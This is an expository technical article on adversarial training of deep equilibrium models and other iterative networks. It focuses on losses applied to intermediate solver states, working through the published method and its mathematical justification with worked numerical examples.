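# Adversarial losses on the intermediate states of iterative networks

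## Iterative networks and adversarial training

An iterative neural network computes its answer by repeatedly applying the same block of layers to a vector called its state. Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. One could read a prediction from the state after each pass through the block, but adversarial training usually penalises only the prediction from the last state. Some researchers now penalise the earlier predictions as well.

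### Networks that repeat one block

An ordinary deep network is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and data passes through the stack once. If all the layers share one set of weights, the stack becomes a loop:

z[t+1] = f(z[t]; x), starting from z[0] = 0

Here x is the input (such as an image), f is the block with learned weights θ, and z[t] is the state after step t. A readout head, often a single linear layer, turns the last state into a score for each class. The trajectory is the full sequence of states for a given input, and the intermediate states are those between the first and the last.

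The x inside the brackets is the input, which is fed into the block again at every step. This is called input injection, and when the starting state is zero, it is the only way for the input to enter the network. It also means that an altered input acts on the state afresh at each step. Because the network is a loop, every state has the same shape, so the readout head can be applied to any of them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) single out input injection and the uniform state shape as what separates such networks from conventional residual networks, whose inner layers often have shapes that the final classifier cannot take.

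In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that in many weight-shared networks each further step changes the state less, until it settles at a fixed point z* that satisfies z* = f(z*; x). They proposed the deep equilibrium model (DEQ), a network defined by that fixed point rather than by a number of layers.

For example, let f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, with x = 1. Starting from 0, the loop visits 1, 1.5, 1.75 and continues towards 2, which is the fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Each application of f halves the distance between any two states, so this block has a contraction factor of 0.5. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) recall in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* that whenever the factor is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that the loop converges to it from any starting state.

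Most trained DEQs lack that guarantee. Monotone DEQs, a restricted family, have it, but they require specially designed layers. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2022), Yang, Pang and Liu adversarially trained a general DEQ with eight forward steps and measured how far each state was from satisfying the fixed-point equation. The relative error stayed above 0.75 at every state. Although the network was built as a DEQ, its outputs came from the state where the computation stopped rather than from a fixed point.

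In practice, a DEQ seldom computes its fixed point by applying the block repeatedly. Instead, a general-purpose numerical root-finder solves the equation f(z; x) − z = 0. Newton's method would need the inverse of the Jacobian at each step, where the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of f(z; x) − z with respect to every entry of the state z. Broyden's method, the usual choice, keeps an approximation to that inverse that takes little compute to update, and corrects it after each step using the change in the residual, f(z; x) − z. It stops when the size of the residual falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

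In the one-number example, Broyden's method with the standard starting setup visits 0, 1 and 2. The first step happens to match applying f once. The second uses an estimate of the slope to reach the answer, 2, whereas applying f again would have given 1.5. The intermediate states of a DEQ are therefore successive guesses by a numerical method, and each depends on the solver's history as well as on f. An argument about how one application of the block affects a disturbance does not automatically apply to them.

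### Gradients that skip the trajectory

Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. The direct method is to store every state and apply the chain rule backwards through all of them, which for K steps takes memory proportional to K, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes. A DEQ can avoid this by implicit differentiation. Differentiate both sides of z* = f(z*; x) with respect to θ, and write J for the Jacobian of f at the fixed point:

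dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and therefore dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ

Multiplying by the derivative of the loss at z* gives the gradient. The formula doesn't depend on the steps the solver took to reach z*, so the computer stores only z*, the input and the block, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% in their language-modelling experiments.

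The inverse is the expensive part. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, point out that J can exceed a million rows by a million columns. Nobody inverts such a matrix. A second run of the solver finds the one vector that the gradient needs, and that had been taking more than 30 Broyden iterations per backward pass. Their substitute is the phantom gradient. Start from z*, take k further damped steps

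ẑ ← (1 − λ)ẑ + λ f(ẑ; x), with λ between 0 and 1

and backpropagate through those k steps alone. Memory now grows with k, a small number fixed in advance, and still not with the length of the solver's run.

Without damping, this truncates the series I + J + J² + …, whose full sum is the inverse. In the one-number example, the exact derivative of z* with respect to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and one, two and three terms of the series give 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Geng and colleagues proved that with enough steps the approximate gradient still points uphill on the loss, so an optimiser can use it to reduce the loss. They reported backward passes 12 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection, and total training 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. Extra terms do not always help. Dandapanthula and Ramdas construct a one-dimensional linear DEQ where adding a second term stops gradient descent from reaching zero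 loss, and damping fixes this.

The exact gradient depends only on z*, and the phantom gradient depends on states computed after z*. Neither depends on the states computed before z*. Yang and colleagues stressed this in 2022 because the standard attacks use the same gradients.

Several other kinds of network are related to DEQs. A neural ODE treats the block as the state's rate of change and integrates it over a span of time, so the output depends on the path the state takes. An unrolled solver implements a fixed number of steps of an optimisation algorithm as layers and learns parts of each step from data. A looped transformer, the language-model version, passes its hidden representation of a text through the same transformer layers several times, and only some designs use input injection. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models.

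### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Much of the work on image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the customary limit on the perturbation is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This means the attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit.

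Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change δ that raises the loss L on the true label y the most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats

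x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each round moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. To see whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker with access only to gradients would not do much better, which is a conjecture about ordinary networks with ordinary gradients.

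PGD-AT runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. Yang and colleagues' 2022 DEQ experiments use ten attack steps of 2/255 within the limit of 8/255, so each weight update requires ten extra gradient computations. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT.

The other common recipe is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With p(x) for the network's predicted class probabilities, the form in practical use, as *SORA* (2026) gives it, is

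minimise over θ the average of [ L(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and the λ here is unrelated to the damping factor above. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is 1/λ = 6. The true label appears only in the first term. The second term penalises disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions, even when both are wrong. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

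A weak attack makes any network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses of plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, vanishes when the network is very confident, which a network can achieve merely by scaling up its scores. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but two cases, and for 13 models by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered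 it as a minimal test, and it should be treated as only that for DEQs, because the gradients that three of the four attacks rely on can mislead (gradient obfuscation).

### The price in clean accuracy

Networks trained to resist attack usually classify ordinary images less accurately. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the training method need not be at fault, and constructed a simple problem in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time. Many others are almost pure noise, each with an average shifted by a small amount η towards the label. Averaging these weak features cancels the noise, so their average alone predicts the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η can shift the weak features towards the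 wrong label, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to below 1%. This change is too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attacker.

Their theorem shows that any classifier for this problem with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ (where δ is now an error rate) has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the distribution itself.

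Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. The two terms need not conflict, since both could be zero, but they do for some distributions. Their example is a line of points whose label flips from each interval of length ε to the next. A perfect classifier has no natural error there, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time but has no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

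TRADES makes the balance between the terms of the decomposition adjustable through a coefficient, 1/λ. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72% and robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argued that photographs do not resemble these constructed distributions. In the benchmark collections, images of different classes lie far enough apart that a classifier could be both accurate and robust, and the paper concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. If so, the trade-off comes from training methods, but this result does not provide a method that finds such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already acknowledged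 that one might exist even while trained networks relied on fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that a network can learn to classify from fragile features alone.

As of late 2026, the question of principle is still open and the practical gap remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. For the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, clean accuracy averaged 7.59 points below that of an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a large improvement since 2017. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists attempts from TRADES onwards to reduce it with new penalties, reweighted examples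 and extra data.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also varies between networks. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on clean images in the sampling scheme raised a small network's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.37 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.64 points. A new loss might therefore improve both accuracies or only trade one for the other, and readers can tell which only if both are reported. Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy in DEQs too. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it cut a very small DEQ's clean accuracy from 78% to 55%.

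### What the usual loss leaves open

When applied to a DEQ, PGD-AT and TRADES are both forms of output-only adversarial training, because they compute their loss only from the prediction at the last state. All steps share one set of weights, so training the last prediction also changes the earlier steps, but no term in the objective limits where an attack can push the earlier states as long as the last prediction is correct. In 2023, Yang and colleagues described these earlier states as under-regulated and proposed an intermediate-state loss, which is an adversarial loss computed from the readout head's predictions for them.

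Such a loss could work in either of two ways. It might keep the whole trajectory close to the clean input's trajectory, which would change how the network computes. Or it might only correct the predictions that the head makes from the intermediate states, while the states themselves still shift under attack.

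## Why constrain the steps before the output

Input injection feeds the altered image back in at every step, so each new state combines a fresh disturbance with whatever the earlier steps passed on. In 2023, Yang and colleagues gave this build-up as one reason for penalising the states before the last one, along with a second reason based on how confident the intermediate predictions are. The build-up argument is sounder, but it applies to fewer networks than it first seems to.

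### How a disturbance builds up

Let z[t] be the state after step t for the clean input x, and z̃[t] the state for the attacked input x + δ. After one more step they differ by

z̃[t+1] − z[t+1] = f(z̃[t]; x + δ) − f(z[t]; x)

Now subtract and add f(z̃[t]; x), which is what the block would produce from the attacked state and the clean input. The triangle inequality gives

‖z̃[t+1] − z[t+1]‖ ≤ ‖f(z̃[t]; x + δ) − f(z̃[t]; x)‖ + ‖f(z̃[t]; x) − f(z[t]; x)‖

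Only the input changes in the first term on the right, so that term measures the fresh disturbance. Only the state changes in the second term, which measures the disturbance carried over from step t. Yang and colleagues correct the input at test time to reduce the fresh disturbance and use the intermediate-state loss to reduce what carries over.

Two constants turn the inequality into a bound. Suppose that changing the input moves the block's output by at most L times the size of the change, whatever the state, and that the block has a contraction factor k. Write d[t] for the gap between the clean and attacked states. Both runs start from zero, so d[0] = 0, and each step gives d[t+1] ≤ L‖δ‖ + k·d[t]. Applying this t times gives

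d[t] ≤ L‖δ‖ · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(t−1)) = L‖δ‖ · (1 − k^t)/(1 − k)

As the number of steps increases, the bound approaches L‖δ‖/(1 − k). A contraction factor of k = 0.5 can therefore double the disturbance added at each step, and k = 0.9 can multiply it by ten. When k = 1, the bound grows by L‖δ‖ at every step, without limit.

For example, in the one-number block z[t+1] = a·z[t] + x, with a between −1 and 1, L is 1 and k is the absolute value of a. If the attacker shifts x by 0.1, the gaps are as follows.

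| a | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.522 | 0.570 | 1.000 |
| −0.9 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

With a = 0.9, only 0.1 of the gap at step 8 is new, and the other 0.47 carried over from step 7. Yang and colleagues had this situation in mind. With a = −0.9, the block reverses the sign of the old gap before adding the new disturbance, so the two largely cancel at every second step. The bound depends only on the size of a, so it is 0.57 at step 8 in both cases, although the true gap for a = −0.9 is 0.03.

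Yang and colleagues derived the inequality for a network that applies its block repeatedly, and offered it as intuition because their own networks use Broyden's method. With a = 0.9, Broyden's method reaches the fixed point at step 2, where the gap is already 1, well above the upper bound of 0.19 for plain iteration. The inequality also does not account for the solver's history, which differs between the clean and attacked runs.

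### When the last state controls the others

If a is positive, the gap grows at every step and is largest at the end. A loss that keeps the last gap small therefore keeps all the earlier ones small too, so a separate penalty on the earlier states would add little.

A weaker result holds for any linear block that is a contraction, provided the network runs to its fixed point. Let the block be z[t+1] = Az[t] + Bx, with contraction factor k < 1, and let e be the difference between the clean and attacked fixed points. The gap at step t is e − A^t·e, whose size is at most (1 + k^t) times the size of e, so no earlier state can be off by more than twice as much as the fixed point. The case a = −0.9 comes close to this limit, because its first state is off by 0.1, or 1.9 times the final 0.053.

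The guarantee does not hold if the network stops early. After eight steps with a = −0.9, the last state is off by 0.03 and the first by more than three times as much. At a = −1 the gap alternates between 0.1 and 0, so the attack would have no effect on the output of a network that stopped at an even step. Stopping early is a realistic concern because the DEQ that Yang and colleagues tested in 2022 was far from satisfying its fixed-point equation.

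It also disappears if the block converges without being a contraction. Take a state with two entries, u and v, and an input with two entries, x₁ and x₂:

u[t+1] = 0.5u[t] + 4v[t] + x₁ and v[t+1] = 0.5v[t] + x₂

This loop converges to the same fixed point from any starting state, but because of the factor of 4, a single step can move two states further apart. Suppose the attacker changes x₁ by −0.4 and x₂ by 0.05. After step 1 and again after step 2, u is off by 0.4. At the fixed point, the two changes cancel in u, and only v is off, by 0.1. If the readout head uses only u, the final prediction is the same as for the clean input, so output-only adversarial training would have no error to correct, even though the earliest predictions may be badly wrong.

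Those early errors matter only if someone uses a state from before the network converges. This happens when the network returns an earlier state as its answer, as in one of Yang and colleagues' defences, or when a limit on computation cuts the run short.

### Predictions, states and the map

One could constrain the map f, the states it produces, or the predictions that the head makes from each state. Constraining the map is the strongest option because, if L and k are small enough, the bound above limits the gap between states at every step for every input. This also limits how far the predictions can move. For a linear head with weight matrix W, the class scores change by at most ‖W‖ times the gap.

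Unchanged scores do not imply an unchanged state. A linear head with weight matrix W gives the same scores when the state changes by any v with Wv = 0, and usually many such v exist. The final layer of the large DEQ that Yang and colleagues trained has 1,680 channels. A linear map from that many numbers to the ten CIFAR-10 class scores has at least 1,670 independent directions in which its input can change without affecting any score. A loss computed from the scores does not directly penalize changes in those directions.

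In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) constructed a classifier whose last hidden layer has two coordinates, only one of which the readout uses. At one point away from the decision boundary, a small change in the input moves the hidden layer 2.04 times as far as the input, but moves the coordinate that the readout uses only 0.42 times as far. They pointed out that movement in the unused coordinate may still matter, since a small change to the readout's weights could make it affect the scores.

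In an iterative network, a change in the state that the head does not detect at one step can reach the scores later, even if the head stays the same, because the block takes in the whole state at the next step. In the two-entry example, the head reads only u, so a change in v at step t does not affect the scores at that step, but the block adds four times that change to u at step t + 1. A loss on the predictions at several steps is therefore more informative than a loss at one step, since a change hidden at one step may affect a later prediction. But it would still miss a change that would reach the scores only if the network ran for more steps, and a change that never reaches the scores can't affect the answer.

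The intermediate-state loss constrains predictions. It may also shrink the gaps between states, though it does not require this, and Yang and colleagues report smaller gaps in a DEQ trained with it. Constraining the states directly can leave the predictions almost unchanged, because the head can adapt. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) penalised the spreading of states over a small network's whole run, but the final layer compensated and the classifications hardly changed.

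Constraining the map gives the firmest guarantees, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) lists several methods that bound or certify it. But too strong a constraint can make the network useless. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a model can have perfectly stable fixed points by giving the same output for every input. That model has L = 0 in the notation above, so no attack can move its state, but it also can't classify anything. A useful network has to respond to the differences between images of different classes while limiting its response to the small changes an attacker can make, and a single worst-case L does not distinguish between the two.

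### Prediction entropy and dynamical entropy

The other reason that Yang and colleagues give starts from how confident the network is at each step. They define the prediction entropy of a state as

H(z[t]) = −Σ p_j log p_j

where p_j is the probability that the head assigns to class j. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum, about 2.3, if they all have the same probability.

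In an adversarially trained DEQ, attacked images tended to end with higher prediction entropy than clean ones, even though the solver came about equally close to a fixed point on both. Yang and colleagues plotted an example in which the entropy fell along the clean trajectory and stayed high along the attacked one. They then compared images with their attacked versions, using four trained networks and 144 variants of PGD. The clean image had the lower entropy more than three quarters of the time on average, and at least 68.79% of the time for every network and attack. Exceptions are expected because a successful attack can also produce a confident wrong answer.

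Yang and colleagues used dynamical systems theory to connect confidence with stability. A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate; it is positive if they move apart and negative if they come together. The classes divide the space of possible states into regions, and the entropy of the system measures how unpredictably a trajectory moves among such regions. Under certain conditions, Pesin's formula equates this entropy with the sum of the positive exponents. Yang and colleagues reasoned that lower entropy therefore means smaller exponents and a more stable network, so they sought to reduce prediction entropy.

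The meaning of "entropy" changes partway through the argument. Young, in *Entropy in Dynamical Systems*, the survey on which the argument relies, defines it as a rate of growth over time and warns against confusing it with measures of spatial complexity. For repeated tosses of a fair coin, the number of possible histories doubles with each toss, so the entropy is log 2 per toss. Prediction entropy instead measures how the probability predicted from a single state is spread over the classes, which involves no growth over time. It can change even when the dynamics don't. For example, multiplying all the head's scores by ten makes most predictions more confident without changing any states.

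Pesin's formula also needs conditions that a network converging to a fixed point does not meet. It applies to smooth, invertible maps that preserve a probability distribution spread over the whole space in the way that volume is. A contraction squeezes everything towards one point, so the only distribution it preserves is concentrated at that point. Without the condition on the distribution, Young gives only Ruelle's inequality, under which the entropy is at most the sum of the positive exponents, so the entropy can be low even when the exponents are large.

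Even where the formula holds, it counts only positive exponents. The exponent of the one-number block is log|a|, which is −0.69 for a = 0.5 and −0.11 for a = 0.9 or −0.9. These are all negative, so all three blocks have zero dynamical entropy, yet the same attack moves their fixed points by 0.2, 1 and 0.053 respectively. The theory also compares trajectories of a single map from different starting points, whereas the clean and attacked runs start at the same point and follow different maps, because the input is part of the map.

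Some evidence still supports a looser connection. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly small changes in the input grew through an ordinary network with 16 hidden layers. They used a finite-time exponent, which suits networks with few steps. On MNIST, images with larger exponents had higher prediction entropy, averaged over ten networks, and the network misclassified more of them. Along a series of attacked images from a 9 to a 4, the exponent rose near the decision boundary and then fell. In a simpler two-dimensional task, however, the ridges of large exponents along the boundary faded as the networks became wider.

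Other results show that low confidence need not mean low stability. For two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions of the same width, Panahi and colleagues proved that the best possible score under cross-entropy training rises linearly with distance from the boundary, so it is equally sensitive everywhere, even though prediction entropy peaks at the boundary. With squared error instead, sensitivity does peak there. Kuehn and Wöhrer deliberately widened the band of low confidence around the boundary by suppressing large exponents early in the run, and regarded this as a gain in robustness. Their more stable network had higher prediction entropy in that band, the opposite of what one would expect from Yang and colleagues' argument.

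High prediction entropy is therefore a reasonable warning sign of an attack, but the theory does not show that lowering it will stabilise a network. The case for the intermediate-state loss is based on the build-up of disturbances, not on entropy.

### Reaching the same end from any start

Other work suggests that the path may not need constraining. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a network path independent if, for a given input, it settles into the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. For example, the block z[t+1] = (z[t] + 1)/2 is path independent because it always approaches 1, whereas z[t+1] = z[t] + 1 is not, because its state always depends on where it began and how long it has run. The paper proposes that path-independent networks make better use of extra steps, and so generalise better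 from easy problems to hard ones.

They measured path independence by running the network on several inputs, then running it again on each input from the end state of another. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two end states for the same input, with a maximum of 1. To check the score, they searched for starting states that would make a network fail. On mazes larger than those used in training, these starting states reduced the accuracy of a network scoring 0.32 from 87.12% to zero, while one scoring 1.00 stayed at 100%.

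Across many trained networks, higher scores went with higher accuracy on harder problems. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks on a task called prefix sum, in which the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Training used strings of 32 bits, and the tests included strings of up to 256. They made three separate changes:

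- **Mixed starts:** about half the examples in each batch began from zero and the rest from random noise.
- **Random depth:** the number of steps varied at random during training, between 3 and 63 for six of the networks and between 32 and 64 for the other six.
- **A penalty on agreement:** the loss rose if the same input reached similar end states from different random starts.

Mixed starts and random depth each produced strongly path-independent networks and improved accuracy on strings of the training length and longer. The penalty lowered path independence and accuracy. These results are better evidence than the correlation alone, though each change may also have affected training in other ways.

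The intermediate states of these networks could be far from finished. Some networks trained with mixed starts and only five steps gave poor answers at that depth, but solved the task perfectly when they ran for many more steps. On the mazes, a DEQ trained with phantom gradients solved 99.96% of problems of the training size, even though its residual of 11.83 meant its states were far from a fixed point. Some accurate networks settled into a small cycle instead of a fixed point. Requiring the right answer at every step could be a mistake in such tasks, because a large maze takes many steps to solve and an early wrong answer may only be unfinished.

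Path independence does not settle whether a network resists adversarial attacks, which change the input and leave the starting state alone. It guarantees that the loop will undo a disturbance to the state if the input is clean from then on. Under an attack, the altered input enters at every step and moves the fixed point itself. The one-number block is path independent for every a between −1 and 1, but at a = 0.9 the attack moves its fixed point ten times as far as the disturbance added at each step. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that people expected DEQs to resist small input changes because a fixed point can attract nearby states, but that experiments showed otherwise.

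We also can't infer much from the mazes about classifying photographs. Anil and colleagues found the same correlation on blurred handwritten digits, but acknowledged that it was less clear whether perception tasks need extra steps. A network that classifies a small photograph in eight steps may lose little if training pushes it to have a good answer by the third step.

Their random-depth experiment also comes close to an intermediate-state loss. Each training run stopped at a random step and computed the loss on the prediction there, so over many runs the loss covered predictions all along the trajectory. They did not attack the inputs, and their aim was a reliable end state rather than a well-behaved path. If an adversarial version works the same way, it might improve robustness mainly by making the end state more reliable.

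More recent work on looped language models also suggests that reaching a stable state is useful. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models that converged to a fixed point kept working the same way when run for more steps than in training, while models that did not converge drifted into different behaviour. But tokens may not all reach a stable state at the same step. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) tracked the model Huginn, which starts each run from a random state, and counted a token as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per step. Tokens in the same text converged at different steps, and a token's position only weakly predicted when it would converge. A loss on the state at any one step would therefore apply to some tokens after they had settled and to others while they were still changing.

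## Building the loss and training with it

Yang and colleagues penalise the earlier states by making a small change to the training objective. For a DEQ whose solver runs for N steps, output-only adversarial training is

minimise over θ and Φ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( h(z̃[N]), y ) ]

where h is the readout head, Φ stands for the head's weights, and z̃[N] is the last state for the attacked image x + δ. In their version, a random state takes the place of the last one:

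minimise over θ and Φ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_i L( h(z̃[i]), y ) ]

E_i is the average over steps i from 1 to N, all equally likely. With N = 8, the loss on the last state has a weight of one-eighth. The label y is the same at every step, so the objective weights getting the right answer after one solver step as heavily as getting it after eight.

Evaluating all eight losses for every image would take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues draw one i at random and use only that state's loss. For a given attacked image, the gradient from a single draw is noisy, but its average over draws equals the gradient of the mean of all eight losses.

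### One training step

With PGD-AT, the most likely reading of their method is as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and draw a step i between 1 and 8.
2. Attack the images with ten rounds of PGD, each of which runs the solver on the current images.
3. Run the solver on the attacked images, starting from zero, and stop at step i.
4. Apply the block five more times for the phantom gradient, recording the computation.
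5. Read out a prediction and compute its loss on the true label.
6. Backpropagate through the head and the five recorded applications, then update the weights.

Drawing i first lets the solver stop at step i, since running it longer would not change the states up to that point.

The paper does not state which readout the attack in item 2 uses. In the objective, a single δ must raise the mean loss over all the steps, but the attack could instead target the drawn state, or the last state as in ordinary PGD-AT. The training speed is a strong clue. Each batch needs eleven solver runs, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. Stopping at a step i drawn from 1 to 8 shortens a run by 44% on average, since the mean draw is 4.5. If only the weight-update run stopped early, this would save at most 4% of the training time. Yang and colleagues measured 39.9 images per second, against 30.2 for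 output-only training, which is 24% less time per image. With TRADES, the speed rose from 24.0 to 30.6. They attribute the gain to shorter solver runs, and a gain of this size implies that the attack's runs stop early too, so the attack probably targets intermediate states as well.

The speeds do not reveal whether one draw serves the whole batch or each round of PGD draws afresh, because both shorten the runs equally on average. The choice affects how hard the training is. Suppose a network has two states and the attacker can choose among three perturbations:

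| Perturbation | Loss at state 1 | Loss at state 2 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The objective as written selects C, and drawing a new i in every round approximates that choice. If the trainer draws i once and then attacks that state, the attack selects A or B to match the draw, and the loss is always 2.0. An attack on the last state always selects B, so half the draws would give zero loss. Fixing the draw before the attack never gives a lower average loss than the written objective, because the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average.

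It is also unclear which state the loss is computed on. The equation applies it to z̃[i] itself, but the solver runs without recording its computation, so gradients from a loss there could reach the head but not the block's weights. Yang and colleagues train with the phantom gradient and five unrolling steps, which normally means computing the prediction after those steps. They also choose which version of the network to keep by its robust accuracy "at the final state after unrolling". The loss is therefore most likely computed on the state five unrolling steps after z̃[i].

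In a block that converges quickly, those five applications remove most of the difference between an early state and the output. In the one-number block with a = 0.5 and x = 1, five undamped applications take the first state from 1 to 1.97, close to the fixed point of 2, so a loss computed there would be almost the same as a loss on the output. With a = 0.9 the fixed point is 10, and the same five applications only reach 4.69. So how much this loss adds to output-only training depends on how slowly the network converges.

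### What the gradient reaches

The computer treats z̃[i] as a constant, so the gradient leaves out how z̃[i] itself depends on the weights. For instance, three plain steps of the one-number block with x = 1 end at 1 + a + a², whose derivative with respect to a is 2 at a = 0.5. If the computer records only the last step, it treats the previous state, 1.5, as a constant and obtains a derivative of 1.5, which has the right sign but is too small.

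The same cut-off affects the attacker, who needs the derivative with respect to the input. Five recorded applications with a = 0.9 give a sensitivity to x of 4.10. The true sensitivity of the state reached is 4.69 if the draw was i = 1, so the gradient captures 87% of it. For i = 8 the true value is 7.46, and the gradient captures only 55%. With plain iteration, an early draw therefore also gives a more complete gradient. This is less clear for Broyden's method, because its early steps can be much larger.

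Because all the steps share one set of weights, an update based on one state also changes the rest of the trajectory. If training lowers a from 0.5 to 0.4, the states 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88 become 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, and the fixed point moves from 2 to 1.67. The first state stays at 1 because the block multiplies a by a starting state of zero. In an ordinary network, a loss read after the third layer would change only the weights of the first three layers.

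Because the steps share weights, an update that corrects the prediction at step 2 could worsen the one at step 8. Drawing the step at random guards against this by training on every step many times. In the training run below, if each batch uses one draw, each of the eight steps is used for roughly 12,000 updates.

### The recipe

Yang and colleagues used a multiscale DEQ, which keeps its state at four image resolutions at once. It has about as many weights as ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with these settings:

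| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Forward solver | Broyden's method, N = 8 steps |
| Backward pass | Phantom gradient, 5 unrolling steps |
| Training attack | PGD, 10 steps of 2/255, limit 8/255 |
| TRADES weight (1/λ) | 6 |
| Optimiser | Adam, initial learning rate 0.001, cosine decay |
| Weight decay | 0 |
| Batch size | 96 |
| Pretraining | 16,000 steps on clean images |
| Total length | 210 epochs, including the pretraining |

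Pretraining takes about 31 of the 210 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. During this phase, a short stack of repeated blocks replaces the solver and there is no attack, which gives the weights a reasonable starting point. The rest is adversarial training, and all of it runs on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card.

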